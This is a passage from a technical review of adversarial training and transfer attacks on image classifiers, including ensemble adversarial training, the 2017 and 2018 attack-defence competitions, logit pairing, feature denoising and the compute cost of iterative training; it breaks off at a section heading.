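The cascade network looks clearly better under white-box I-FGSM, but that attack takes only five steps at a budget of 4. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which ran for up to 2,000 steps, there was almost no difference between the three networks. The numbers are small, but nothing in them suggests that training on iterative examples transferred from another network gave real white-box robustness. Athalye and colleagues later measured low accuracy on a cascade-trained network, which is consistent with this.

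The last column is more surprising. Against attacks from an undefended network, cascade training was 14 points worse than using no borrowed examples and 21.5 points worse than Ensemble Adversarial Training. A second set of networks gave the same ranking, with accuracies of 82.7% for Ensemble Adversarial Training, 80.5% without borrowed examples and 62.1% for cascade training. Cascade training did better against some defended sources, so it isn't always worse. Its training examples were stronger, but they came from models unlike the one this attacker used. This agrees with the domain-adaptation bound, which depends on how closely training attacks resemble future attacks and has no separate term for the strength of the training attacks.

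### Borrowing from earlier states of the same network

Ensemble Adversarial Training needs fully trained source models. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* avoids this by saving copies of the network as it trains. The developer saves a copy each time the training loss has fallen by 0.2 and stops once the loss is below 0.5. Each copy in turn then serves as the fixed source for a quarter of an epoch. Every batch contains clean images and FGSM examples from both the current network and the saved copy.

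The method was motivated by a weakness in single-step training. A network trained on its own FGSM examples resists FGSM examples made with its final parameters, but those made with its early checkpoints still fool it. The paper measures this by attacking the finished network with examples from checkpoints saved after each epoch and reporting the lowest accuracy across checkpoints. The results on CIFAR-100, where all the networks had the same architecture, were as follows.

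| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| Ensemble (three choices of sources) | 65.4–65.7% | 54.6–56.1% | 35.7–37.4% | 14.3–16.0% |
| Gray-box | 70.8% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 67.4% |

On this measure, Ensemble Adversarial Training is worse than the method it was meant to improve. It did better on CIFAR-10, scoring 31–35% at 16/255 against 22.9% for self-generated training, but the ensemble-trained networks were ResNet-34s and the others were ResNet-18s. Gray-box training reached 60.8%.

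There are good reasons to doubt that the gray-box figures measure general robustness. The test uses FGSM examples from checkpoints of the network, the same kind of examples used in gray-box training. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 is also higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, whereas true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation limit increases. Gradient masking could produce this rise, and so could label leaking, since the paper trains with plain FGSM instead of a variant that hides the correct label. An iterative attack would help settle the question, but the paper tests only single-step attacks.

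The method shows that a source need not be a separate model. Saving old parameters requires storage and loading time but no additional training run.

### A direct comparison with iterative training

None of these experiments compares training on borrowed examples with PGD training. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) made that comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 while testing a new attack, AdvGAN. In AdvGAN, a generator network learns to turn any image into an adversarial example. A second network learns to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards natural-looking results. In the black-box version, the attacker alternates between updating the generator and updating a local imitation of the target, and queries the target on the newly generated examples in each round.

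The attacker did not know about the defence and attacked the original, undefended model. Xiao and colleagues then tested the resulting images on versions of the model trained with three kinds of adversarial training. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. For the two older attacks, FGSM and an optimization attack, they generated the examples on a different undefended architecture. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

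| Training | MNIST: FGSM | Optimization | AdvGAN | CIFAR-10: FGSM | Optimization | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated FGSM | 3.1% | 3.5% | 11.5% | 13.58% | 10.8% | 15.96% |
| Ensemble | 2.5% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 10.49% | 9.6% | 12.47% |
| Iterative | 2.4% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 22.96% | 21.70% | 24.28% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded about twice as often against iterative training as against Ensemble Adversarial Training. Ensemble training also did better when the attacker had the undefended model's parameters. In that test, AdvGAN succeeded 14.3% of the time against ensemble training and 29.5% against iterative training on a ResNet, and 13.9% and 20.8% on a wider one. The MNIST results are too close to favour either method. AdvGAN succeeded less often against ensemble training in the black-box test, but less often against iterative training on two of three architectures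 when the attacker had the parameters.

The CIFAR-10 gap probably reflects clean accuracy more than robustness. PGD training lowers clean accuracy a lot on CIFAR-10, and adversarial examples from an undefended copy barely raised the error of Mądry and colleagues' network above its clean level of about 13%. Xiao and colleagues list no clean error for their defended networks, but three quite different attacks all had success rates between 21.7% and 24.3% against iterative training. One would expect such similar rates if success includes mistakes the network makes without an attack.

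A later test does not reproduce the gap either. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) compared the same three defences against attacks computed on undefended models. PGD examples succeeded 8.1% to 11.4% of the time against every defended CIFAR-10 network.

The ensemble-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Xiao and colleagues were the better choice for a developer who expects only attacks like these, prepared on undefended models by someone unaware of the defence. Such a developer cares about the total number of mistakes, and these networks made fewer, even if clean errors explain the whole difference.

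## Competitions and later attacks on the released models

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks that test it. In 2017, Google Brain organised a competition for the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in which independent teams wrote both attacks and defences. Tramèr and colleagues supplied their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 as a baseline defence and published the model during the competition. In 2026, researchers were still testing new attacks on it and on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks.

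### Rules and scoring

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on the same images, then every defence on all the altered images. An attack program had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images and no access to the defences it would face. For each batch, the organisers picked a perturbation budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 at random and clipped the altered images to stay within it.

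A defence d earned one point for each altered image it classified correctly. Its score was its average accuracy over all attacks:

score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) Σ_a Σ_k [ d(a(I_k)) = y_k ]

Here A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, and the bracket is 1 if the defence gives the correct label y_k for image I_k after attack a, and 0 otherwise. After the competition, the organisers also computed a worst-case score, which was the defence's accuracy under the single attack that reduced it most.

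A defence's average score can be far higher than its worst-case score. The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted in the final round. A defence that classified every image correctly under 144 of them and none under the other would average 99.3% but have a worst-case score of zero. The average also included many weak attacks. Of the 156 attacks submitted, 65 were targeted, and the organisers found these much weaker than the untargeted ones. A real attacker can choose the best attack available, so the worst-case score is closer to what a defender needs to know.

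The images were easier to classify than ImageNet's. The organisers collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand, which favours pictures a classifier already gets right. They gave teams 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final.

### From first place to 56th

The ensemble-trained model scored 95.3% in the first development round, in August 2017, the highest of 70 submissions. The runner-up scored 89.9%. The model classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points on average. Its clean accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set is 79.8%.

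Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, so attackers could compute gradients on it and other teams could build defences around it. They report that most of the top submissions in the final round were built around it. The table gives selected results from the 107 defences in that round.

| Rank | Team | Defence | Average accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL | network trained to remove perturbations | 95.3% | 11.8% |
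| 2 | iyswim | released model with random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | erko | smoothing filter and several adversarially trained models | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | released model with random changes to the image | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | baseline | released model alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The score of the released model alone fell from 95.3% to 77.3% between the first round and the final. The images were different, the attacks had improved, and many attackers now had the model's parameters, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. The worst-case figure of 1.9% is about what one would expect from a white-box attack.

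Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences incorporating their method had better worst-case accuracy. The winner's accuracy dropped to 11.8% under one attack, while Rafael Moraes's defence kept at least 53.6% under every attack, including those that targeted the released model directly. The training method does not fully explain this result, because the same model without the random changes kept only 1.9%. The attackers also did not know about those changes and had optimised their examples for the model without them.

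Yerkebulan Berdibekov, the sole member of team erko, ran tests that help separate the two contributions. He attacked several networks with a modified Carlini–Wagner attack at 16 grey levels, with and without a filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of a small neighbourhood.

| Target | Source models | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception ResNet v2 (ens) | seven undefended networks | 23.8% | 30.6% |
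| Inception ResNet v2 (ens) | nine networks, including the target | 95.0% | 39.4% |
| Inception v4, undefended | seven other undefended networks | 80.6% | 75.6% |

On the ensemble-trained network, the filter greatly reduced the error when the attacker had used the network's own gradients, but raised it when the attacker had used only undefended networks. The network's resistance to attacks from undefended networks therefore came from its training, and the filter mostly removed the attacker's advantage from having the network's parameters. The percentages are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests a sample of 160 images, but most of these differences are too large to be due to chance.

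### Why iterative attacks began to transfer

The case for the released models relied partly on the poor transfer of iterative attacks. Team TsAIL, which won both attack tracks and the defence track, found a way to improve transfer that adds little computation. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares making an adversarial example to training a model. The source models correspond to the training data, and an unseen target model corresponds to the test data. An I-FGSM example can overfit by reaching a peak in the source model's loss that other networks do not share. Methods that reduce overfitting in training should then also improve transfer.

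Their remedy was momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients and uses its sign to choose the next step:

gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) }

With μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally. Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel value is 3, −2, 3 and −2 over four steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, ending where it began. The running sums are 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the momentum attack moves it up four times. The attack thus follows the trend of the source network's loss rather than some of the small bumps specific to that network. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made successive steps point in more similar directions. As the number of steps rose to ten, I-FGSM's success on other networks gradually fell, while the momentum attack's stayed high.

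Data augmentation is another remedy for overfitting. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient at some of the steps. This favours patterns that survive small changes of size and position over those that work only when their pixels line up exactly with the source model's filters, and the surviving patterns are more likely to affect other networks. Team iyswim had already used the same operations as a defence.

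An attacker can improve transfer by using the source model's skip connections. In a ResNet, each block computes z + f(z), where the skip connection carries z forward unchanged and f is a small group of layers called the residual module. The derivative of a block is therefore 1 + f′, and the gradient through three blocks contains the product (1 + f₁′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₃′). In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) multiply each f′ by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the part of the gradient that passes through one residual module is multiplied by a half, the part that passes through all three is multiplied by an eighth, and the part that follows only the skip connections is unchanged. This requires no extra gradient computations.

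Wu and colleagues tested this change on an undefended Inception v3 at 16/255. It raised the success rate of 10-step PGD examples from 36.0% to 65.5% when the source was DenseNet-201, a network with many skip connections, and from 26.6% to 44.8% when the source was ResNet-152. They found the effect by experiment, and their explanation is less developed than the one for momentum. Plausibly, the residual modules contribute more of what is specific to the source model.

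### What the attacker had access to

Success rates against the released models depend heavily on which source networks the attacker used. The table compares three conditions under which Xie and colleagues attacked the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. The perturbation budget was 15 grey levels in the first two rows and between 4 and 16 in the last.

| Source models | Momentum | Momentum with resizing |
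|---|---|---|
| most effective single undefended network | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| four undefended networks and the other two ensemble-trained ones | 15.8% | 39.4% |
| eight networks, including the target | 95.4% | 92.4% |

The last row is essentially a white-box attack, although the attacker divides the effort among eight networks. It reproduces the set-up of the winning entry in the competition's untargeted track. Other leading teams also used the released models. Sangxia, which placed second in both attack tracks, used the Inception ResNet v2 as one of its source models, and team iwiwi trained a network to produce perturbations with that model's gradients as one of its inputs. The competition's final round is therefore poor evidence of how well the released model withstands attackers who lack its parameters.

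The middle row describes an attacker who does not have the target network but has two others trained in the same way. This is still a black-box attack under the definition of Tramèr and colleagues, which lets a non-interactive attacker know the training procedure and repeat it. Sangxia's entry used neither of the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks as a source, but still fooled them on 62.8% and 58.1% of images at 16/255. It fooled an undefended Inception v4, which it also had not used as a source, on 91.7%.

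The first row, whose source is an ordinary public classifier, is closest to the original 2017 test. By that standard, the released model still looked strong in 2018. Dong and colleagues' attacks from a single undefended source had likewise succeeded on at most 15.7% of images, with a perturbation limit of 16 grey levels. They based their claim that ensemble-trained networks are vulnerable to black-box attacks on attacks whose sources included the sibling models. Those attacks succeeded on 23.3% of images for the Inception ResNet v2 and on about 40% for one of the Inception v3 networks.

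### Attacks from robust sources

An attacker can also use a source model defended by a different method. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained an Inception v3 on PGD examples, with an added penalty that keeps the network's scores for a clean image and its adversarial version close together. They then used it to attack an ensemble-trained Inception v3. The strongest attack was iterative and aimed at a random wrong class, with perturbations of up to 16/255. It reduced the target's accuracy to 47.1%, compared with 66.6% in the worst black-box result from the original paper.

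Kannan and colleagues suggest that the attack was strong because its source network had been trained on an iterative attack, whereas the sources in the original tests were undefended or trained on attacks of one or two steps. The experiment does not confirm this, since the penalty on the scores may also have affected transfer. Even under this attack, the ensemble-trained network did not do badly by comparison. In the same black-box tests, Kannan and colleagues' logit-paired network kept 46.7% accuracy, and a network they trained on PGD examples and clean images kept 36.5%. But the second network was also very weak under white-box attack, so it does not represent successful iterative training well.

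In December 2025 experiments by Awad and colleagues, adversarially trained sources produced stronger examples than standard sources did, which supports the explanation across many more networks. The team trained 36 architectures but measured transfer from eight sources (four small architectures, each in a standard and a robust version) to sixteen larger targets. For each combination of standard and robust training, they averaged the results over 32 pairs of networks and 2,000 images.

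The pattern held within each family of architectures. When source and target were both robust, the target's average accuracy was 9.02% for attacks between convolutional networks and 11.95% for attacks between vision transformers. Attacks from one family to the other were also stronger when the source was robust. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual design. However, all the robust networks were trained with the same method, and none was an ensemble-trained model from 2017.

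Some kinds of adversarial training produce weak sources for transfer attacks. In Berdibekov's tests, examples computed on the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 and the three ensemble-trained networks together fooled an undefended Inception v4 only 21.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% for examples from undefended networks. All four adversarially trained sources had trained only on single-step examples. A test that includes an adversarially trained source may therefore be much easier or harder than one with undefended sources, depending on how that source was trained.

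Defenders can no longer assume that attackers lack robust source models. Kannan and colleagues needed a large training run to obtain theirs, but attackers can now download the models that Awad and colleagues released.

### The 2020 amendment

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a section on later work to their paper, reporting that the best attack then known, by Wu and colleagues, reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22% at 16/255. All the models in their main results table have error rates of at least 78% under such attacks. In their own tests, the strongest transferred attack had left the same model with 73.0% accuracy. The 22% and 73.0% figures come from different samples, but Wu and colleagues used only images that all their source models classified correctly, which should make their test easier for the target model.

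In the amended abstract, Tramèr and colleagues claim "stronger robustness to black-box attacks" and warn that more elaborate attacks can transfer much better and reduce the models' accuracy. They maintain that their training still improves robustness to these attacks, but they also write that iterative adversarial training has superseded their results and is the state of the art against a fixed type of perturbation, in both white-box and black-box settings. This is a large retreat from the original case for the method, which was that black-box robustness was an achievable goal on ImageNet when white-box robustness was not.

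### Newer attacks from a single undefended network

By 2026, attackers no longer needed sibling models or robust source models. Liu, Ye and colleagues computed their adversarial examples on one undefended Inception v3 in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The July 2026 version reports success rates of 96.2% and 93.3% on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks and 89.7% on the Inception ResNet v2.

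Liu and colleagues' method, FRO, extends random resizing. At each step, it makes 21 copies of the current image. It cuts each copy into blocks, stretches some and shrinks others while keeping the overall size, and then tilts the whole picture as if the viewer had moved. It averages the gradients from the copies and takes a momentum step. They describe this as an attack on an implicit ensemble, because a fixed network behaves like a slightly different network when a different transformation comes before it. Averaging the gradients keeps the directions that many of these variants share.

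The next table shows attacks transferred from an undefended Inception v3 over time. The first three rows come from Dong and colleagues, the fourth from Xie and colleagues, and the last two from Liu and colleagues. CWT, another attack based on input transformations, dates from 2025.

| Attack | Budget (grey levels) | Gradients per image | Inception v3 (ens3) | Inception v3 (ens4) | Inception ResNet v2 (ens) |
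|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 1 | 11.3% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 16 | 10 | 7.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Momentum | 16 | 10 | 15.1% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Momentum with resizing | 15 | about 19 | 14.3% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| CWT | 16 | 210 | 92.6% | 89.8% | 84.2% |
| FRO | 16 | 210 | 96.2% | 93.3% | 89.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because results depend on the choice of images and settings. For the plain momentum attack on ens3, Xie and colleagues measured a success rate of 8.9%, while Dong and colleagues measured 15.1%. Resizing did help within a single experiment, however, and such differences are unlikely to explain a rise from under 10% to almost 90% on the Inception ResNet v2. Four other recent attacks in the same comparison, two of them from 2025, succeeded on 76.1% to 82.9% of images for that network, so the result does not depend on one method.

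The source in these tests has the same architecture as one of the fixed models that supplied training examples for all three targets. According to the domain-adaptation argument, a future attack that resembles the training attacks should do limited harm. The defence failed here because the attacker searched for adversarial examples much more thoroughly, which suggests that how the attacker uses the source model matters at least as much as its similarity to the training sources. This result is consistent with the theorem of Tramèr and colleagues, which does not cover much stronger attacks, but it leaves little of the practical protection they had hoped for.

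### A fixed target under improving attacks

The released models' parameters have not changed since 2017, so a higher success rate at the same perturbation budget means that later attacks found harmful perturbations that earlier ones missed. The low success rates of 2017 and 2018 therefore depended as much on the attacks used as on the networks.

The attacks on these three released models do not show how well the training method could work with better examples. A developer could generate FRO examples on several fixed models and train a new network on them. Each example would take about 210 gradients instead of one, although the developer could compute them in advance. None of these attack papers tries this training approach. The new network might resist FRO but still fail against a later attack, as the released models did.

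Repeated testing on public targets also gives researchers feedback that an attacker who cannot query the target would lack. Xie and colleagues, for example, measured success on networks that included the released models before choosing how often to transform the image in their competition test. Such tuning can make an attack look more effective than it would be against an unfamiliar defence. Liu and colleagues chose their settings using undefended targets, so this concern applies less to their result.

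A high success rate against ensemble-trained networks is also not evidence about iterative training unless the same attack is tried on both. Liu and colleagues included a model trained with the iterative method that Mądry and colleagues introduced. FRO succeeded on 43.0% of images against that model and on at least 89.7% against the ensemble-trained ones. The other five attacks succeeded on 37.8% to 41.6% of images against the iteratively trained model, and such similar rates suggest that many of these errors may also occur on clean images. The networks were existing defences, not matched to differ only in training, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction on CIFAR-10, where weaker transferred attacks succeeded less often against ensemble training than against iterative training.

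## Large training runs: iterative training on ImageNet and its cost

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative adversarial examples from ImageNet. The training used a lot of computation, produced no gain in robustness and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. They thought that resisting such a wide range of inputs might require a much larger network. Tramèr and colleagues cited this failure when they turned to black-box robustness in 2017. By the end of 2018, two large training runs had shown that iterative training could work on ImageNet, although the first was only barely successful.

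### The first PGD runs

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues at Google Brain trained an Inception v3 on PGD examples. A run took about six days on 53 workers, three of them backups, with one P100 graphics card each. Each worker handled 32 images, so every update used 1,600 images. The workers had to update the network together, because when they updated it independently, some gradients came from out-of-date parameters and training converged poorly.

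Each batch mixed clean images with PGD examples, which worked better for them than the pure min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. All attacks in training and testing were targeted at a chosen wrong class. They tested with eight kinds of attack, using up to ten steps and budgets of up to 16/255, and reported the lowest accuracy. The table gives top-1 accuracy for Inception v3 networks.

| Training | White-box | Black-box |
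|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.7% | – |
| Self-generated Step-LL | 1.5% | – |
| Ensemble | 1.3% | 47.1% |
| PGD, mixed batches | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| PGD, mixed batches, logit pairing | 27.9% | 46.7% |

PGD training on its own raised white-box accuracy by less than three percentage points over the single-step methods, and it was more than ten points less accurate than Ensemble Adversarial Training against transferred attacks. Given these results, few developers would have thought the extra gradient computations worthwhile. Only the result in the last row suggested that iterative training was promising on ImageNet, and that result did not hold up.

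### Logit pairing and its failure

Logits are the scores that a network assigns to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial version:

Loss = J + λ (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²

Here J is the usual adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of image xᵢ, and m is the number of pairs. If the logits for three classes are (5, 1, 0) on the clean image and (3, 2, 0) on the adversarial one, the squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Kannan and colleagues argued that in ordinary adversarial training the network learns only that both images show, say, a cat, and that the penalty adds the information that they show the same cat.

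A network can also lower the penalty without becoming more robust. Halving every logit in the example cuts the squared distance from 5 to 1.25 and leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The model's evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the target class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpy surface with a dip close to the image, so gradient descent needed more steps to find harmful perturbations.

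Kannan and colleagues replied that the 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues add in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that the broken model was trained with logit pairing on clean images, without the mixed PGD batches that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended. The 0.6% was therefore measured on a different network from the one in the table. Xie and Yuille came closer to testing that network in 2019, when they trained a ResNet-101, following the published settings as far as they could. It kept 38.1% accuracy under a 10-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack.

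Mosbach and colleagues also tested several combinations on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with targeted PGD at a budget of 16 grey levels. The first row of the table shows another model that Kannan and colleagues released, after first training it on full ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues trained the other models from scratch.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
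|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model with logit pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial, pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial, pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model scores highest under the short attack and lowest under the long one. Pairing still added about four points when half of the training data was clean. With only adversarial images, it added 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Two variants need no adversarial examples and so take less compute. One pairs random clean images, and the other penalises large logits. Both ended below 1%.

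### Thirty steps and 128 graphics cards

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained on adversarial images alone and used a much longer attack. For every batch they ran 30 steps of PGD with a step size of one grey level and a perturbation limit of 16, targeting a random wrong class. The attack started from the clean images for one batch in five and from random points within the perturbation limit for the rest. They used batches of 4,096 images on 128 V100 GPUs and trained for 110 epochs, which took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152.

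The ResNet-101 kept 49.7% accuracy under a 10-step white-box attack at the full budget, and the ResNet-152 kept 52.5%. Kannan and colleagues had reported 30.2% for a ResNet-101 with logit pairing. Some of the gap exists because their figure is the lowest accuracy across eight attacks. Xie and Yuille's copy of that network scored about eight points higher under a single 10-step attack.

The failure of logit pairing had made a long attack the more important test. With 2,000 steps, the ResNet-152's accuracy fell to 39.2%, so the 10-step figure had overstated its robustness by 13 points. Accuracy changed little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, but an attack that has stopped improving can still have missed adversarial examples. The attack also used random target classes, which made the test easier for the model than an untargeted attack would have been. Even so, no earlier ImageNet defence had come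 close to this result.

After iterative adversarial training, the ResNet-152 classified 62.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. Ensemble Adversarial Training had lowered clean accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.2 points. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was more accurate under the transferred attacks of 2017, at 73.0%, than this ResNet-152 was on clean images.

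### Denoising blocks

The network in the paper's title goes a step further. Xie and colleagues noticed that a perturbation too small to see in the pixels causes strong activity deep inside an ordinary network, in parts of the image where there is nothing relevant. They inserted blocks that smooth these internal feature maps. In the best version, each position i in the map receives a weighted average of the features at all positions:

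yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and C is the sum of the weights. A small learned layer then processes the result, and a skip connection adds back the block's original input, because smoothing can remove useful detail along with the noise.

Four such blocks raised the ResNet-152's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.6% under the 2,000-step attack, and from 62.3% to 65.3% on clean images. Extra parameters alone do not explain the gain, since blocks with the learned layer but no smoothing did worse than every smoothing variant. Removing the learned layer lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the skip connection the network did not train.

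But denoising contributed less than PGD training. It added about three percentage points to the 39% that PGD training alone achieved, and with ordinary training it made no significant difference to accuracy on clean images.

### Black-box tests and the 2018 competition

Xie and colleagues also tested their networks against the five best attacks from the 2017 competition, with a budget of 32 grey levels, twice that used in training. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all five altered versions correctly. Goodfellow had recommended this per-image worst-case measure, which is much harsher than the average score used for the 2017 ranking. The winner of that ranking, team TsAIL's perturbation remover, scored 0.04% on this test, and 13.4% when the two attacks most effective against it were excluded.

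The plain ResNet-152 with PGD training scored 43.1%. Adding four denoising blocks raised this to 46.4%, and adding one after every residual unit raised it to 49.5%.

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) used the same rule, with 48 unknown attacks, secret images and a budget of 32. An entry based on this method won with 50.6% accuracy, ahead of the runner-up at 40.8% and all other teams at below 10%. The winner was a single network, a ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks throughout, and it classified each image from a single crop. In a separate white-box test at a budget of 16, its accuracy was 40.4% against a 100-step attack.

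These results are the best early evidence that iterative training also protects against transferred attacks. They do not settle the comparison with Ensemble Adversarial Training, because Xie and colleagues did not test an ensemble-trained network. Kannan and colleagues measured 47.1% for one, but against a single attack at half the budget, so that figure cannot be compared with 43.1% against five attacks at once. The numbers suggest that iterative training works better, but a proper comparison would run the same attacks on both kinds of network.

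### Why it worked in 2018

The two 2018 runs differed in network, optimiser, learning rate, number of GPUs, attack length and share of clean images. Xie and Yuille worked out which differences mattered. In their reproductions of logit pairing, changing the optimiser, learning rate, starting points and number of GPUs left accuracy under a 2,000-step attack between 0.7% and 3.3%. Lengthening the training attack from 10 steps to 30 raised it to 23.0%.

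The other important change was removing the clean images from the batches. The two factors also interact, as the next table shows. It gives a ResNet-152's accuracy under the 2,000-step attack at a budget of 16 grey levels.

| Steps in training | Adversarial only | Clean and adversarial | Clean and adversarial, logit pairing | Clean and adversarial, separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 38.3% |
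| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | about 0% | 0.3% | 31.2% |

Training on adversarial images alone worked nearly as well with five-step attacks as with thirty-step ones. When the batch also included clean images and used ordinary normalization, robustness disappeared as the training attack got shorter. Kannan and colleagues had used mixed batches and, by Xie and Yuille's account, ten-step attacks, which is close to the worst combination in the table. This explains much of their 3.9%, but not all of it, because they had measured it with short attacks.

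The harm from including clean images in training batches may depend on the perturbation size. Xie and Yuille found that mixed batches gave stable robustness at 8/255, and they suggest that smaller perturbations leave clean and adversarial images similar enough to share one set of normalization statistics. But mixed batches later failed for Rebuffi and colleagues at 4/255, which makes it doubtful that small perturbations avoid the problem.

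Network size mattered less than Kurakin and colleagues supposed in 2016, since a ResNet-101 was large enough for iterative training to work. Extra depth still helps iterative training more than ordinary training. Going from 152 layers to 338 added 2.4 points of robust accuracy in iterative training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training.

### The cost in gradient passes

The papers measure training compute in different ways, and Tramèr and colleagues give no running times, so the totals below are estimates calculated from the published settings. They are counted in gradient passes. One gradient pass is a forward and backward computation for every image in ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million.

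Updating the network takes one pass per epoch. An attack adds one pass for each of its steps, multiplied by the share of images for which the developer computes a new attack. With E epochs, K gradients per attack and a share a, the total is

passes = E × (1 + aK)

Training on self-generated Step-LL examples has K = 1 and a = ½, because half of each batch stays clean. For ens3, a would be 1/6 if the developer stored the gradients of the two fixed sources in advance, because only the third of the adversarial examples that come from the network being trained would need a new gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did not store them, so a is again ½.

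| Training | Epochs | Passes per epoch | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated Step-LL, Inception v3 | 187 | 1.5 | about 280 |
| Ensemble (ens3), gradients stored | 280 | 1.17 | about 327 |
| Ensemble (ens3), as actually run | 280 | 1.5 | 420 |
| 5-step PGD, ResNet-152 | 110 | 6 | 660 |
| 10-step PGD, ResNet-152 | 110 | 11 | 1,210 |
| 30-step PGD, ResNet-152 | 110 | 31 | 3,410 |

The 30-step run needed about eight times as many passes as the ensemble run, or ten times as many as an ensemble run with stored gradients. For a developer who cares only about attacks of the kind tested in 2017, ensemble training saves a lot of computation.

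But the method needs fewer than thirty steps, and most of the computation that white-box robustness on ImageNet seemed to require could be avoided by simplifying the training recipe. Five-step PGD without clean images takes 660 passes, about 1.6 times the computation of the ensemble run, and the resulting network kept 35.9% accuracy under a 2,000-step white-box attack. The ensemble-trained Inception v3 kept only 1.3% under attacks of ten steps or fewer.

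Tramèr and colleagues point out that, if the gradients are stored, their method takes less computation per batch than training on self-generated examples. This is true, but by the table's figures the ens3 network needed so many more epochs that its total would still have been higher, at 327 passes against 280. The figure of 327 may be too high, because they attribute the slow convergence partly to their small batches, which stored gradients would have made unnecessary. On Inception ResNet v2 the gap in epochs was much smaller, with 175 for ensemble training and about 160 for training on self-generated examples. Stored gradients would therefore have brought ensemble training's total below the other method's, at about 204 passes against 240.

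The amount of work in a pass varies between networks. Xie and colleagues trained two plain ResNets for 3,410 passes each, but the one with 152 layers took 37% more time than the one with 101. The 101-layer network took about 4,900 GPU-hours on V100s, and the 152-layer network about 6,700. Kannan and colleagues trained for six days on 50 working P100s, an older GPU, which comes to 7,200 GPU-hours. The estimates for ensemble training also leave out any computation used to train the source models.

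### Storing the gradients

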